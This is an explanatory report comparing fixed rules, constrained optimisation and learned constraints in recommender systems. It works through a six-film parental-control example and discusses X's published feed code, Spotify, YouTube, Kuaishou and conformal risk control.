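# Fixed rules and learned constraints in recommender systems

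## How a recommender chooses, and where a constraint can enter

A recommender system is software that picks a few items from a large collection of films, posts, songs or articles to show a particular user. Recommenders produce YouTube's homepage, the Facebook feed and a streaming service's row of suggested films. In most recommenders, a model predicts from past behaviour how the user will respond to each item, and the system shows the items with the best predicted responses.

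Parents, doctors, regulators and users often want to limit what is recommended in ways that such predictions do not. The traditional method is a fixed rule, such as never showing items from a named source or category. In 2018, researchers at IBM proposed that the recommender instead learn the limit from examples of acceptable and unacceptable items. Other proposals build the limit into the calculation that selects items, or state it in ordinary language for a language model to apply. Whether any of these improves on a fixed rule depends partly on how the recommender selects items.

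### From the whole catalogue to a few items

Platforms keep most details of their systems secret, but Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, found much the same design wherever company posts, staff papers and leaked documents gave enough detail. The first step is moderation, in which automated filters remove items that break the platform's policies or flag them to be ranked lower later. Removal typically happens once and applies to all users.

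Candidate generation then cuts the remaining items, which may number in the millions, to 500 or so that might interest the user. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) notes that the starting pool on a large platform can reach billions, so this step has to be computationally light and doesn't analyse any item closely. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as putting recall (not missing relevant items) ahead of precision (not admitting irrelevant ones). Later stages can discard irrelevant items, but they cannot recover relevant ones that this step missed.

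Ranking gives every candidate a number. On most platforms the number starts from predictions: a model trained on past engagement estimates the probability that this user will like this post, comment on it, share it and so on, and the system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, reproduces a simplified formula from Thorburn and colleagues:

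value = 1 × P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × (expected viewing time) − 6 × P(fake account) − 7 × P(low-quality news) − 10 × P(clickbait)

In this formula, a share counts ten times as much as a like, and the last three terms lower the scores of items the platform would rather not promote. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) separates two tasks that such a formula combines: estimating the probabilities, which is forecasting and can turn out right or wrong, and setting the weights, which is the platform's judgement about what each reaction is worth. X, formerly Twitter, gave a predicted reply a weight of 13.5 in the code it published in 2023, and had cut it to 5.0 in the weights it published in August 2026.

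So far the system has scored each item independently, so the top places may all go to posts about the same political story. Re-ranking adjusts the order based on the whole list. Instagram's Explore page has lowered the scores of successive posts from the same account, and YouTube has experimented with capping the number of very similar videos in any run of videos. *E2E-GRec* (2025) lists fairness and monetisation among the aims that platforms add at this stage. The top items in the final order form the slate, the set that the user sees together.

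*A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces a single post through the same stages in the software that X released in 2025. The system gathers about 1,700 candidates and drops any that are more than 48 hours old. A model predicts 15 kinds of engagement for each remaining post, and a weighted sum of these predictions gives the base score. If the post is a reply from an account that the viewer does not follow, the default settings multiply its score by 0.75 twice, for a combined factor of 0.5625. After scoring, if X has enabled the option, four filters remove posts that Grok, X's language model, has flagged as gore, adult content, spam or violence. The remaining posts go into the timeline along with advertisements and other inserts.

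### What reward leaves out

A recommender is designed to maximise a reward, which may be a rating, a click, minutes watched, or a weighted sum of such signals. It predicts the reward from the context, which is the information available at the time of choice about the user, the item's features, the time and the situation.

Suppose a parent sets up an account for a child on a film service. If the child watches a slasher to the end and gives it five stars, the recommendation earns a high reward and the system will offer more like it. The calculation leaves out the parent's objection because it uses only the viewer's response. *Incorporating Behavioral Constraints in Online AI Systems* (Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) uses this case and treats the constraint as independent of the reward, because a film can earn a high reward and still be one the parent would refuse. A more accurate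 model of the child would not solve the problem, since it would only improve predictions of what the child enjoys.

One reply is that this attacks a crude notion of reward. Platform practitioners writing in Lawfare point out that real recommenders draw on survey answers, the freshness of content and other signals as well as engagement. The correction is fair, and it matters most for adults who choose for themselves. Brown argues that what people click and view is poor evidence of the desires they endorse on reflection, and Li and Gao cite an audit in which X's timeline amplified divisive posts that its users said they did not want. Asking users what they want can narrow the gap between their clicks and their considered desires. It does little for the parent, because even a perfect survey of the child would not capture the parent's judgement.

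Six invented films illustrate the difference. Each has a predicted reward, which the recommender has computed for the child, and an unsuitability score, which the parent would give it on a scale from 0 (no objection) to 1.

| Film | Predicted reward | Unsuitability |
|---|---|---|
| A: slasher (Horror) | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| B: ghost comedy (Horror, Comedy) | 0.80 | 0.1 |
| C: graphic war drama | 0.70 | 0.8 |
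| D: animated adventure | 0.60 | 0 |
| E: nature documentary | 0.40 | 0 |
| F: teen romance | 0.55 | 0.2 |

One studio made both A and D. The slate holds three films, and its reward and unsuitability are the sums over the three. With no constraint, the recommender sorts by predicted reward and shows A, B and C. Their total reward is 0.90 + 0.80 + 0.70 = 2.40, and their total unsuitability is 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.8 = 1.8. Of the twenty possible slates of three from the six films, this one has the highest reward, and only the slate of A, C and F is more unsuitable by the parent's measure.

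B is the child's second favourite and the parent barely minds it, so the two columns are not simply opposites. A good constraint would keep B and remove A and C, but the recommender does not have the right-hand column. It has predicted rewards and descriptive facts such as the studio and the Horror label.

### Three places to intervene

A constraint can remove candidates before the system scores anything. *X For You Feed Algorithm* (X, 2026), the company's own description of the code behind its main feed, includes several such removals. Posts from accounts that the user has blocked or muted never reach the scoring model, and neither do posts that contain a muted keyword. Removing an item this early saves the computation needed to score it, and no later prediction can bring it back. However, the check can use only what is known about the item at that stage, and it must be fast enough to run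 on every candidate.

A constraint can also lower an item's score. X's model predicts how likely the user is to block the author, mute the author or report the post, and these predictions carry negative weights. A post predicted to be unwelcome can still be recommended, but its score is lower. The film account could similarly reduce the scores of A and C in proportion to an estimate of how strongly the parent would object.

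The remaining place for a constraint is the slate. X runs a visibility filter for spam, violence and gore after it has selected the top posts, so the filter examines far fewer items than there were candidates. This allows slower and more careful checks, but it can leave the slate short. If the recommender picks films A, B and C and a check on the finished slate removes A and C, the child has only one film to choose from unless the system goes back for replacements. If the same check had run on the candidates, four films would have remained for three places.

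Some norms make sense only for a whole slate. A model that scores each film separately cannot express "no more than one frightening film at a time", for example. X's ranking model by design scores each post without reference to the other candidates, which keeps the scores consistent and reusable. Other norms apply across days of viewing. Francesca Rossi, who led the IBM work, told VentureBeat in 2018 that her team had so far dealt with single recommendations and meant to go on to sequences of actions, where something harmless once may do harm when repeated.

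In some newer systems, these places are harder to tell apart. A generative recommender produces the identifiers of the items to show one after another, much as a language model produces words. Most often it only supplies candidates to an ordinary ranker, according to *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026). But OneRec, a system from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, replaces the whole sequence of stages, and Tencent's engineers aim to do the same in *TGR* (2026). *Gryphon-v2* (2026) describes how the developers of several deployed generative recommenders train them further using rewards, which may come from user feedback or from a second model that has learned users' preferences. A designer could still filter the inputs or outputs, but there may be no separate score from which to subtract a penalty. A constraint usually applied as a penalty would then have to be built into the training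 or the generation step.

### Hard and soft constraints, and two kinds of error

A hard constraint is a limit that no amount of reward can outweigh, while enough reward can outweigh a soft one. In the formula above, an item with a clickbait probability of 0.5 loses 5 points, but a 0.5 probability that the user will share it adds those 5 points back. X's discount on replies from strangers is also soft. At the default settings, such a reply outranks an undiscounted post if its base score is more than about 1.78 times the post's.

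Removing an item from the candidate list is a hard constraint, and subtracting points from its score is a soft one. A constraint on the slate can be either kind. YouTube's cap on similar videos is a hard constraint on the finished order, and Instagram's penalty for successive posts from one account is a soft one. A very large penalty comes close to a hard constraint, but it doesn't guarantee that an item is left out. Subtracting ten points from A and C would put them below every other film in the table, but if the service had only A, B and C, a recommender that always fills three places would still show all three. The parent may well want both kinds, a hard constraint for the slasher and a soft one for the teen romance at 0.2, which might be worth showing to a child who would love it.

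Either kind can over-block, removing items that the norm's author would have allowed, or under-block, letting through items that the author would have refused. A parent who puts B, the ghost comedy, at 0.1 would presumably allow it, so a filter that removes it over-blocks. A filter that leaves in C, the war drama, under-blocks. The standard in both cases is the parent's judgement, so although a child who misses the slasher has lost something, that loss is not evidence of over-blocking.

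The counts of over-blocked and under-blocked films have to be read together, because a filter can avoid all under-blocking by removing every film, or all over-blocking by removing none. The two errors are also not equally bad. Blocking B reduces the child's predicted reward by 0.80 minus the predicted reward of its replacement, while the recommender does not measure the harm of letting C through. The parent has to decide how many films like B to give up to avoid showing one like C.

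### Four positions

With a static rule, the parent excludes films by a listed attribute, such as a studio, a keyword or the Horror label. Constrained optimisation adds a limit on unsuitability to the calculation that picks the slate, so the system chooses the slate with the highest reward within that limit. With a learned constraint, a teacher, here the parent, marks some films as acceptable and others as unacceptable, and a model infers the limit from these examples. With a written policy, the parent states the norm in ordinary words ("mild scares are fine, graphic violence is not"), and a language model applies it to each film.

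A single service can use several of these methods at once. X already combines muted keywords, negative weights and labels from a language model. The disagreement is over which method should enforce a norm that somebody cares about, and it involves three issues. The first is accuracy, meaning which method removes A and C, keeps B, and does as well on a catalogue of thousands. The second is whether the norm carries over when a seventh film arrives, when a younger sibling takes over the account, or when the family watches together. The third is control, meaning who sets the constraint, who can override it and who can check it. In practice, the methods already seem to differ in how easily they can be checked. Bekavac and Mayer could read X's 48-hour limit straight from the code, but for Grok's labels they found only the filter that acts on each label, with no definition of what makes a post "spam".

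## The case for explicit rules

X's 48-hour limit on the age of posts is about as simple as a static rule can be. Most other static rules differ from it only in the attribute they check.

### Blocks, mutes, source lists and categories

The narrowest rules name individual items or sources. For example, a user can block an account so that the recommender stops showing its posts, or a parent can block a channel or a single film. A source list covers many sources at once, and can either block the listed sources or allow only those. A parent who allows only ten channels sets a far stricter rule than one who blocks ten, because the first rule also excludes every unlisted channel.

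Keyword rules check an item's text. Someone who has not yet seen the film *Dune* might mute the word "dune" to avoid spoilers. The rule will also remove a post about coastal erosion that mentions a dune, and it will miss a post that gives away the ending without using the word.

Category rules rely on labels someone else assigned, such as a genre or an age rating. These rules save the parent from examining each film, but the person who assigned the label may have had a different purpose. For example, a distributor labels a film Horror mainly so that horror fans can find it.

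Some listed attributes match the norm much more closely than others. A user who blocks a former colleague's account wants to see nothing from that account, so the rule captures the wish almost exactly. For the parent in the film example, Horror is only a proxy for content that would upset the child. The usual complaint that static rules are too blunt applies to proxies, but much less to a block on a named account.

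### Why fix the answer in advance

Anyone who reads the rule "no films labelled Horror" can tell, without running any software, whether it excludes a given film. The parent can check the rule against the catalogue, and a studio knows before release that the label will keep its film off the child's account. A studio that objects can dispute whether its film belongs under Horror or whether Horror belongs on the list. If the parent agrees, one edit changes the rule for the next request, without collecting new examples or retraining a model.

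Platforms value that speed too. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian report on the code that X released in August 2026, describes a label reserved for emergencies. Posts with this label appear only behind a warning and stay out of the home feed. X can restrict a post this way by applying the label, without a new model.

Checking an author against a fixed list also takes a tiny fraction of the computation that a prediction needs. A static rule works from the first day, before the system knows anything about the user, and it keeps a listed item out however high the item's predicted reward. But the rule depends on how items are labeled, so a rule against horror will miss a slasher that its distributor has filed under Thriller.

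A parent who bans Horror knows that the rule will make mistakes, such as blocking a harmless ghost comedy. Defenders of explicit rules reply that a rule is no longer a rule if it is set aside whenever it seems to give the wrong result. Somebody would have to judge every film against the parent's underlying purpose, and the parent could no longer predict what would be blocked. The parent accepts some known errors because the alternative is to trust someone else's judgement about exceptions. This argument is strongest when whoever or whatever makes that judgement is biased towards finding exceptions, as a recommender built to maximise viewing is. It is weak when the parent makes the exceptions, because a parent loses nothing by banning Horror and then unblocking one film.

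Legal scholars have weighed the same choice for statutes. In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, as with a speed limit. They leave a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, for a court to define afterwards. Lawmakers therefore work out a rule's content once, whereas drivers and courts must work out what a standard requires each time the question comes up.

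The number of cases therefore matters. Suppose a parent needs 60 minutes to draw up a list of excluded categories, or 5 minutes to read the reviews of one film and decide about it individually. If applying the list takes no time, it saves work once there are more than 60 / 5 = 12 films to check. More generally, let F be the cost of writing the rule, r the cost of applying it once and s the cost of judging one case without it. Over N cases the rule is cheaper when

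F + rN < sN, or N > F / (s − r)

A parent choosing among six films does better to judge each one. X considers more than a thousand posts to fill a single feed, too many for a person to judge individually. The formula includes only labour, not the harm from mistakes. It also assumes that s stays well above r. If a language model could judge films with almost as little effort as checking them against a list, most of the saving would disappear, and the rule would need another justification.

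Kaplow also argues that people's conduct is more likely to reflect a rule announced beforehand than a standard whose content is decided later, because they can more easily find out what the rule requires. A learned constraint resembles a rule in that training fixes its content before a new film arrives, but a studio cannot read that content and adjust to it. However, a studio that can read a rule can also evade it, for instance by relabelling its slasher film.

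How precise a rule is does not depend on when it is set. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, describes precision as how finely a command distinguishes between kinds of behaviour. A rule fixed in advance can still make many distinctions. So when a ban on Horror blocks a harmless comedy, the ban may be too simple, and a more detailed rule might correct the error.

### The six films under different rules

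The film account shows how much the detail matters. Each rule below removes some of the six films, and the recommender then fills the three places with the remaining films that have the highest predicted rewards.

| Rule | Slate | Total reward | Total unsuitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | A, B, C | 2.40 | 1.8 |
| Block the studio that made A | B, C, F | 2.05 | 1.1 |
| Block Horror | C, D, F | 1.85 | 1.0 |
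| Block Horror and war | D, E, F | 1.55 | 0.2 |
| Block war, and block Horror unless it is also Comedy | B, D, F | 1.95 | 0.3 |

Blocking the studio removes the slasher, but it also removes D, the animated adventure, which the parent does not object to, and it leaves the graphic war drama in place. A studio's name carries little information about whether a film suits a child. The slate's unsuitability falls mainly because the worst film happened to come from the blocked studio.

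The parent blocks Horror to protect the child, but this rule makes both kinds of error. It over-blocks B, the ghost comedy, and under-blocks C, the graphic war drama, which moves up to first place because the two films above it are gone.

Adding war to the list solves that problem. Total unsuitability drops to 0.2, all of it from the teen romance, but the slate leaves out the ghost comedy. Compared with the last rule in the table, the slate has E in place of B, which lowers the child's predicted reward by 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 and unsuitability by only 0.1. Many parents would consider that a bad tradeoff, but one who cannot watch every film might accept it to have a rule that is easy to state and check.

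The last rule removes A and C and keeps B, as the parent wanted, and still uses only genre labels. A list banning A and C by title would produce the same slate. However, the rule and the list were both easy to write because all six films were already in view. In a catalogue of thousands, some war films will be gentle and some horror comedies gory, so the exception for Comedy will let in films that the simple ban would have stopped.

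### Rules that state conditional preferences

Exceptions become hard to manage once several attributes matter together. A conditional preference network, or CP-net, is a more orderly way to write them down. It records which value of a feature somebody prefers, other things being equal, and the preference can depend on other features. *Building Ethically Bounded AI* (Rossi and Mattei, 2018) gives the example of a car buyer who prefers red if the car is a convertible.

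Take two features of a film: whether it is horror, and whether its tone is light or serious. The child's CP-net might contain these statements:

- Horror is better than other genres.
- If the film is horror, serious is better than light.
- If the film is not horror, light is better than serious.

They rank serious horror first, then light horror, then light films of other genres, and finally serious films of other genres. This matches the order of the predicted rewards for the slasher, the ghost comedy, the animated adventure and the nature documentary. The parent's CP-net might rank other genres above horror and light films above serious ones. Light films outside horror would then come first and serious horror last. The parent's preferences would not determine whether light horror ranks above a serious film of another genre, because each is preferred on one feature. A CP-net without circular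 dependencies produces a partial order, in which some pairs may have no ranking.

A CP-net can represent preferences compactly. Ten yes-or-no features describe 1,024 kinds of film, and a CP-net can order those films with one short table per feature, as long as the preference for each feature doesn't depend on too many others.

Andrea Loreggia and colleagues, whose work Rossi and Mattei summarise, use one CP-net for a person's preferences and a second for ethical priorities. To compare the two, they use an efficient approximation of the distance between the full orderings. If the result is below a threshold, the system follows the person's own preferences. If it is above, the system works through the person's ordering until it finds an acceptable compromise, as defined by a second threshold on the distance between decisions.

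A simpler measure than theirs can illustrate the procedure. The parent's CP-net ranks five pairs of film types, and the child's reverses four of them. If the first threshold allows at most two reversals, the system does not automatically recommend the child's favourite. It then compares the child's choices, in order of preference, with the parent's first choice, a light film outside horror. Serious horror differs from that choice in both features, and light horror differs in only one. If the second threshold allows one difference, the system skips the slasher and recommends the ghost comedy, which a ban on Horror would have removed.

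CP-nets are more expressive than lists but depend just as much on good labels. In the same example, the graphic war drama and the nature documentary are both serious films outside horror, so these CP-nets treat them as identical, although the parent rates one at 0.8 and the other at 0. A third feature for graphic violence would separate them, but somebody has to think of that feature and then label every film for it.

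The first threshold can also let through something the parent would refuse, because it applies to the orderings as a whole. Suppose the child and the parent agree on nine features and disagree only about graphic violence. The distance between their orderings might be small enough to pass, and the child would then get a first choice that includes graphic violence. A designer could tighten the threshold or add a flat ban on violence. Either way, the parent can read each statement in the CP-net but would have to do some calculation to predict what the system will show, so the CP-net loses some of the simplicity of a list.

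The method is also difficult to apply in practice because it needs a CP-net for the child, whereas most recommenders hold a learned model that predicts engagement. Rossi and Mattei acknowledge that preferences and ethical limits are easier to compare when both use the same format, and that it is not yet clear how to measure the distance between a set of rules and a learned model. They also note that CP-nets cannot express everything that richer logics can. They had worked on both this method and the IBM proposal to learn constraints from examples, and they did not present the second as a replacement for the first. They wanted designers to be able to combine the two, for instance by putting rules around a system that learns its goal from data.

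### Which rules X kept

X has built something close to that mixture. When it published the code behind its main feed in January 2026, X announced, "We have eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics from the system." A hand-engineered feature is a signal that programmers define, rather than one that a model learns from data. Business Today's *Decoding X's algorithm* described the change as a shift from manually set rules to artificial intelligence, although its summary of the steps included removing posts with muted keywords.

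X's claim concerns how the system determines relevance. The same document lists ten filters that run before the model scores anything. Most remove posts such as duplicates, the user's own posts and paywalled posts the user cannot open. Only two, the filters for muted keywords and for blocked or muted accounts, carry out the user's instructions. Antipov reports that both remained in the much larger release of August 2026.

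That release also included the weights X gives to its predictions, so a predicted block can be compared with an actual one. The weight on the probability that the user will block the author is −31.2, so a 1 per cent chance of a block takes 0.312 points off a post's score. The weight on the probability that the user will share the post by copying its link is 20, so a 1.56 per cent chance of such a share cancels the penalty. Once the user has blocked the author, X removes the post however likely the user is to share it.

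The weights proved harder to understand than filters such as the one that removes posts from blocked accounts. A predicted report has a weight of −234 and a predicted like has a weight of 0.5, and people soon claimed that one report cancels out 468 likes. The day after the release, X's developers pointed out that the weights apply to probabilities, and that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. Publishing a weight therefore doesn't fully show its effect, which also depends on predictions that readers cannot see.

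X probably keeps these two filters, despite its strong commitment to learned ranking, because a block is an instruction from the user. A model that inferred the user's wishes from past behaviour would be estimating something the user had already stated. X is only one company, but it is good evidence that static rules survive where they closely match the norm. It is much weaker evidence for a genre ban, where the label is only a proxy.

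X also kept fixed numbers elsewhere. According to Antipov, X multiplies the score of each further post from the same author by a factor that halves with every appearance, down to a minimum of 0.25. Another mechanism lifts recent posts from small accounts towards roughly the fifteenth or sixteenth place in the feed, using cut-offs such as 1,000 views and 24 hours. These numbers are soft constraints, but people chose them and others can read them.

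X's safety filters combine a fixed rule with a learned judgement. The fixed rule states explicitly what each label does. For example, posts labelled as spam or as containing malicious links may remain visible to an author's followers while the system stops recommending them to strangers. Pensler's *Auf GitHub* reports that Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, presented the filter systems as part of the published code. But ETV Bharat's *X ने खोला अपना एल्गोरिदम* (2026) notes that X withheld the system in which Grok predicts whether a post breaks the rules, to stop people from exploiting it. This is the evasion problem again, since outsiders can avoid a label more easily when they know precisely what triggers it.

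This kind of secrecy makes a system's preferences harder to detect, a problem that explicit rules largely avoid. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the computational social scientist Gregor Wiedemann judged the January code less transparent than it first appeared. He said earlier versions had directly revealed a preference for Elon Musk's posts. Critics can find a preference that programmers write into code, but a model can acquire a similar one in training without any line of code that states it.

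X is still changing the learned part of its system. In October 2026 Musk announced one new model to predict how long users will spend viewing a post and another to find posts that they will read to the end. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* notes that he did not say whether all users had them yet. Both models are for finding and ordering posts, a task X had already given to learned models in January.

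## The case for putting the constraint inside the optimisation

Constrained optimisation limits the amount of unsuitable material directly instead of excluding a label such as Horror, so the recommender can keep a harmless film that the label would have excluded. However, the parent has to say how much unsuitable material is acceptable.

### A limit on expected cost

The method needs a reward and a cost for every item. The cost measures how strongly the item goes against the norm, and in the film example it is the parent's unsuitability score. The recommender then solves this problem:

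maximise E[reward] subject to E[cost] ≤ α

E is the expected value, or the average over the system's users, the situations it is used in, and any randomness in its choices. Engineers often call the limit α a budget.

A blocklist is a special case of this problem in which every listed item has a cost of 1, every other item has a cost of 0, and α is 0. Since no cost is negative, the average can be 0 only if listed items never appear. If Horror is banned, films A and B have a cost of 1, and the best slate without them is C, D and F, the same slate the filter produced.

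A parent can loosen a ban written this way by raising α or by grading the costs, and the effects are very different. Suppose the parent keeps the Horror label as the cost but allows one horror film per slate. A and B have the same cost, so the recommender picks the one the child prefers, which is A, the slasher. The slate becomes A, C and D, with a predicted reward of 2.20. Its unsuitability by the parent's scores is 1.7, compared with 1.8 with no constraint. A looser limit helps the parent only if the costs distinguish the slasher from the ghost comedy.

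### Turning the limit into a price

The film service could compare all twenty possible slates of three. A platform that picks ten items from 500 candidates would have more than 10²⁰ slates to compare, so it needs a shortcut. The usual one, named after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, gives each item a single score:

score = reward − λ × cost

Here λ is the amount of predicted reward that offsets one unit of unsuitability. At λ = 0.6, a film with 0.1 more unsuitability than another needs at least 0.06 more predicted reward to rank as high. X's negative weights have the same form, but X fixes the weights and accepts whatever quantity of unwanted posts results, whereas in constrained optimisation somebody fixes the quantity and the algorithm finds the weight.

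The algorithm finds it by raising λ when the slate is over budget and lowering it when there is room to spare:

new λ = λ + η × (cost − α), or 0 if the result is negative

The step size η controls how fast the price λ changes. With a budget of 0.3 for the whole slate, a step size of 0.2 and λ starting at 0, the recommender first picks A, B and C. Their total unsuitability exceeds the budget by 1.5, so λ rises to 0.30. The slate is now A, B and D, which is still 0.7 over, so λ rises to 0.44. The slate stays the same at that price, and λ rises to 0.58. Film F then overtakes the slasher, the slate's unsuitability is exactly 0.3, and λ stops changing.

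Only four slates ever appear, whatever the price:

| λ | Slate | Total reward | Total unsuitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.125 | A, B, C | 2.40 | 1.8 |
| 0.125 to 0.5 | A, B, D | 2.30 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | B, D, F | 1.95 | 0.3 |
| Above 0.75 | B, D, E | 1.80 | 0.1 |

At λ = 0.6, for example, the scores are 0.74 for B, 0.60 for D, 0.43 for F, 0.40 for E, 0.36 for A and 0.22 for C. The slate of B, D and F has a higher reward and a lower unsuitability than the slate from blocking Horror, which had a reward of 1.85 and an unsuitability of 1.0. The genre rule also produced B, D and F, but only after someone thought of adding an exception for horror comedies.

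The improvement comes from the graded scores. A parent who had them could remove every film above 0.3 and get B, D and F without any λ. Somebody has to score the whole catalogue, on a scale where adding the scores makes sense. By setting a budget for the total, the parent accepts that one graphic war drama at 0.8 is as bad as four teen romances at 0.2 each.

### When no single price finds the best slate

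With a budget of 0.9, the best slate is B, C and D, which has a reward of 2.10 and uses the whole budget. No value of λ selects it. When λ is below 0.5, the selected slate uses at least 1.0, which exceeds the budget. When λ is just above 0.5, the selected slate is B, D and F, which has a reward of 1.95 and uses only 0.3, leaving two thirds of the budget unused. Varying λ can find only slates on the upper convex hull of reward plotted against budget use, and B, C and D lies below it.

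The system can close this gap by choosing between slates at random. If it shows A, B and D on six evenings out of seven and B, D and F on the seventh, the average unsuitability is (6 × 1.0 + 0.3) / 7 = 0.9 and the average reward is 2.25. This satisfies the formal constraint, which limits expected unsuitability. The parent may still object, because the child now sees a slasher film on most evenings.

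Large platforms also put constraints inside the optimisation for practical reasons. *From Prediction to Incrementality* (2026) describes a system that assigns hundreds of possible items to tens of millions of users in each round. It replaces each yes-or-no choice with a probability and sets a penalty for using up each limit that all the users share. Once the penalties are fixed, the system can choose for each user separately, which splits the work into millions of small problems. The computation in each step grows in proportion to the number of user-item pairs. With a standard interior-point solver, it grows with that number to the power 3.5, so doubling the pairs multiplies the work by about 11. When the inputs are stable, starting from the previous round's penalties already achieves over 99 per cent of the optimum.

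LinkedIn uses the same approach. In the *DuaLip-GPU Technical Report* by Dexter, Rahmattalabi and colleagues (2026), each price changes according to the amount used minus the limit, as in the film example. Their new solver runs at least ten times faster than its predecessor. Its limits cover things like budgets and how often a campaign may appear, so it is evidence that the arithmetic scales, but provides little evidence about whether anyone can score unsuitability.

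### Limits on an item, a slate, a session and a platform

A budget of 1.0 for the whole film slate would allow A, B and D, because two mild films leave room for a slasher. A parent who never wants the slasher needs a limit on each film. But a per-film limit doesn't control the total. With a maximum of 0.2, three films like the teen romance would all pass and bring the total to 0.6. A designer can impose both limits.

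In an early paper, *An Algorithmic Framework to Control Bias in Bandit-based Personalization*, Celis, Kapoor and colleagues (2018) studied recommenders that learn by trying items and observing the response. Without constraints, such a system concentrates on whatever type of content a user responds to most. Their method sets a minimum and a maximum probability for each group of content. In their example, neither Republican-leaning nor Democratic-leaning articles may exceed 75 per cent, so a committed Republican still gets at least 25 per cent Democratic-leaning articles. The system personalises freely within each group.

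They measured regret against the best policy that respects the limits, since a policy without limits could earn far more. For their faster algorithm, the bound on regret grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from a thousand rounds to a million only doubles it. In their experiments, keeping the difference in what two kinds of user see below 1 − x cost roughly 20x per cent of revenue, for x under one half, so a maximum difference of 0.6 cost about 8 per cent. The published version, *Controlling Polarization in Personalization* (Celis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2019), applied the method to conservative and liberal news articles and to film ratings.

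Limiting the probability of showing each kind of article does not guarantee a mixed feed. If a system draws ten articles independently, each with a 75 per cent chance of being Republican-leaning, about 5.6 per cent of feeds will contain nothing else. Limiting the share of Republican-leaning articles in the slate itself prevents this.

Spotify has tested a slate limit of this kind on a generative recommender, which picks tracks one after another. In *Stochastic Primal-Dual Decoding for Multiobjective Generative Recommender Systems*, Moor, Kretschman and colleagues (2026) require a minimum amount of designated content in each playlist. At every position, the system scores each track by its relevance plus a weight, λ, times its contribution to that minimum. It picks the track with the highest score and then updates λ. Suppose that three tracks out of ten must be designated, or 0.3 per position.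 With a step size of 1, choosing a designated track roughly halves λ, while choosing any other track raises it by about 35 per cent. Designated tracks therefore get a large boost while the playlist is behind its target and a smaller one once it is ahead.

In a live test with about a million users, this method raised the designated content's share of streams by 5.44 per cent compared with no constraint, while a fixed weight raised it by 3.60 per cent. Minutes played did not fall, and the skip rate rose by 0.16 per cent, compared with 0.42 per cent for the fixed weight. In offline tests on Amazon data, re-ranking a finished slate could not reach high targets, because the designated items were rare and the relevance model had seldom selected any. This result supports applying the constraint while the slate is being built.

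Spotify's limit is a minimum for a type of content, not disclosed in the paper, that the company wants to promote. The same mathematics works for a maximum, because keeping total unsuitability under 0.3 in a slate of three is the same as keeping total suitability above 2.7. But the constraint is soft, so a playlist can still fall short of the minimum, though the theory bounds by how much. A larger step size tightens that bound but reduces relevance somewhat.

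Limits over a longer period need a different model. A Markov decision process describes a series of choices in which each one changes the situation for the next, and a constrained Markov decision process adds limits on totals over the whole series. *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation* (Cai, Xue and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Kuaishou, models everything from opening the app to leaving it as one such series. The system must maximise total watch time while keeping likes, follows and shares above set minimums.

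The usual method, which adds each constraint to the objective with a weight, worked badly there. Every video produces watch time, but a user may go through dozens without liking one, so a model trained on the combined signal learns little about likes. Each constraint also needs its own weight, and testing each combination of weights takes another long training run. Cai and colleagues instead trained one policy for each kind of response, then trained the main policy for watch time while keeping it close to the others. This method beat the alternatives in live tests, and Kuaishou launched it fully. However, staying close to a policy that earns likes does not guarantee a stated number of them, so the launched method gave up the explicit minimums in the original problem.

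YouTube sets minimums for secondary measures, averaged across the whole platform. Its engineers found that unrelated changes, such as a new model architecture, kept pushing these averages below the minimums. *ACT* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that finds new weights on a regular schedule, such as daily. For a small fraction of requests, YouTube shows two randomly chosen candidates in prominent positions and records the response. The system then works out which of the two each possible set of weights would have ranked higher, estimates the secondary measures from the responses to the higher-ranked candidates, and keeps the smallest weights that meet every minimum.

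To test the automatic weights, the engineers deliberately altered a model so that one measure would drop. The measure fell by 13.40 per cent with a fixed weight and by 2.25 per cent with automatic weights. Routine retraining moves it by only about 0.8 per cent, so the limit still did not fully hold. One reason may be that the offline estimates are imperfect. Their correlation with live results was 0.82 across 100 past experiments.

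### Setting the cut-off from users' flags

All of these methods depend on accurate costs. Suppose a model estimates the costs and gives the graphic war drama 0.1 instead of 0.8. At λ = 0.6 the drama's score rises to 0.64, and the slate becomes B, C and D. The recommender calculates the slate's unsuitability as 0.2, within the budget of 0.3, but the parent would put it at 0.9. Optimisation makes such mistakes worse than choosing items at random would, because it favours items whose costs are underestimated.

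Conformal risk control checks the scores against recorded responses instead of relying on them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed the general method in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), and De Toni, Purificato and colleagues adapted it to unwanted recommendations in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025). They define a slate's risk as the fraction of its items that the user flags, for instance by pressing "Do not recommend".

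The recommender gives each item a score, such as its predicted relevance or the probability that the user will not flag it. It removes everything below a threshold t and shows the highest-ranked items that remain. To choose t, the designer sets aside a calibration set of past cases in which the users' flags are known. For each possible threshold, the designer computes the risk in every case and takes the average, R(t). The chosen threshold is the lowest one that satisfies

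n/(n + 1) × R(t) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of calibration cases. The theorem then guarantees that the expected risk for a new case is at most α.

Rearranging gives R(t) ≤ ((n + 1)α − 1)/n. For a limit of 5 per cent and 999 calibration cases, the measured risk must be at most (50 − 1)/999, or about 0.049. With 19 cases it must be 0. With fewer than 19, no measured risk is low enough, so the method uses the strictest threshold. The system therefore removes more when the calibration set is small.

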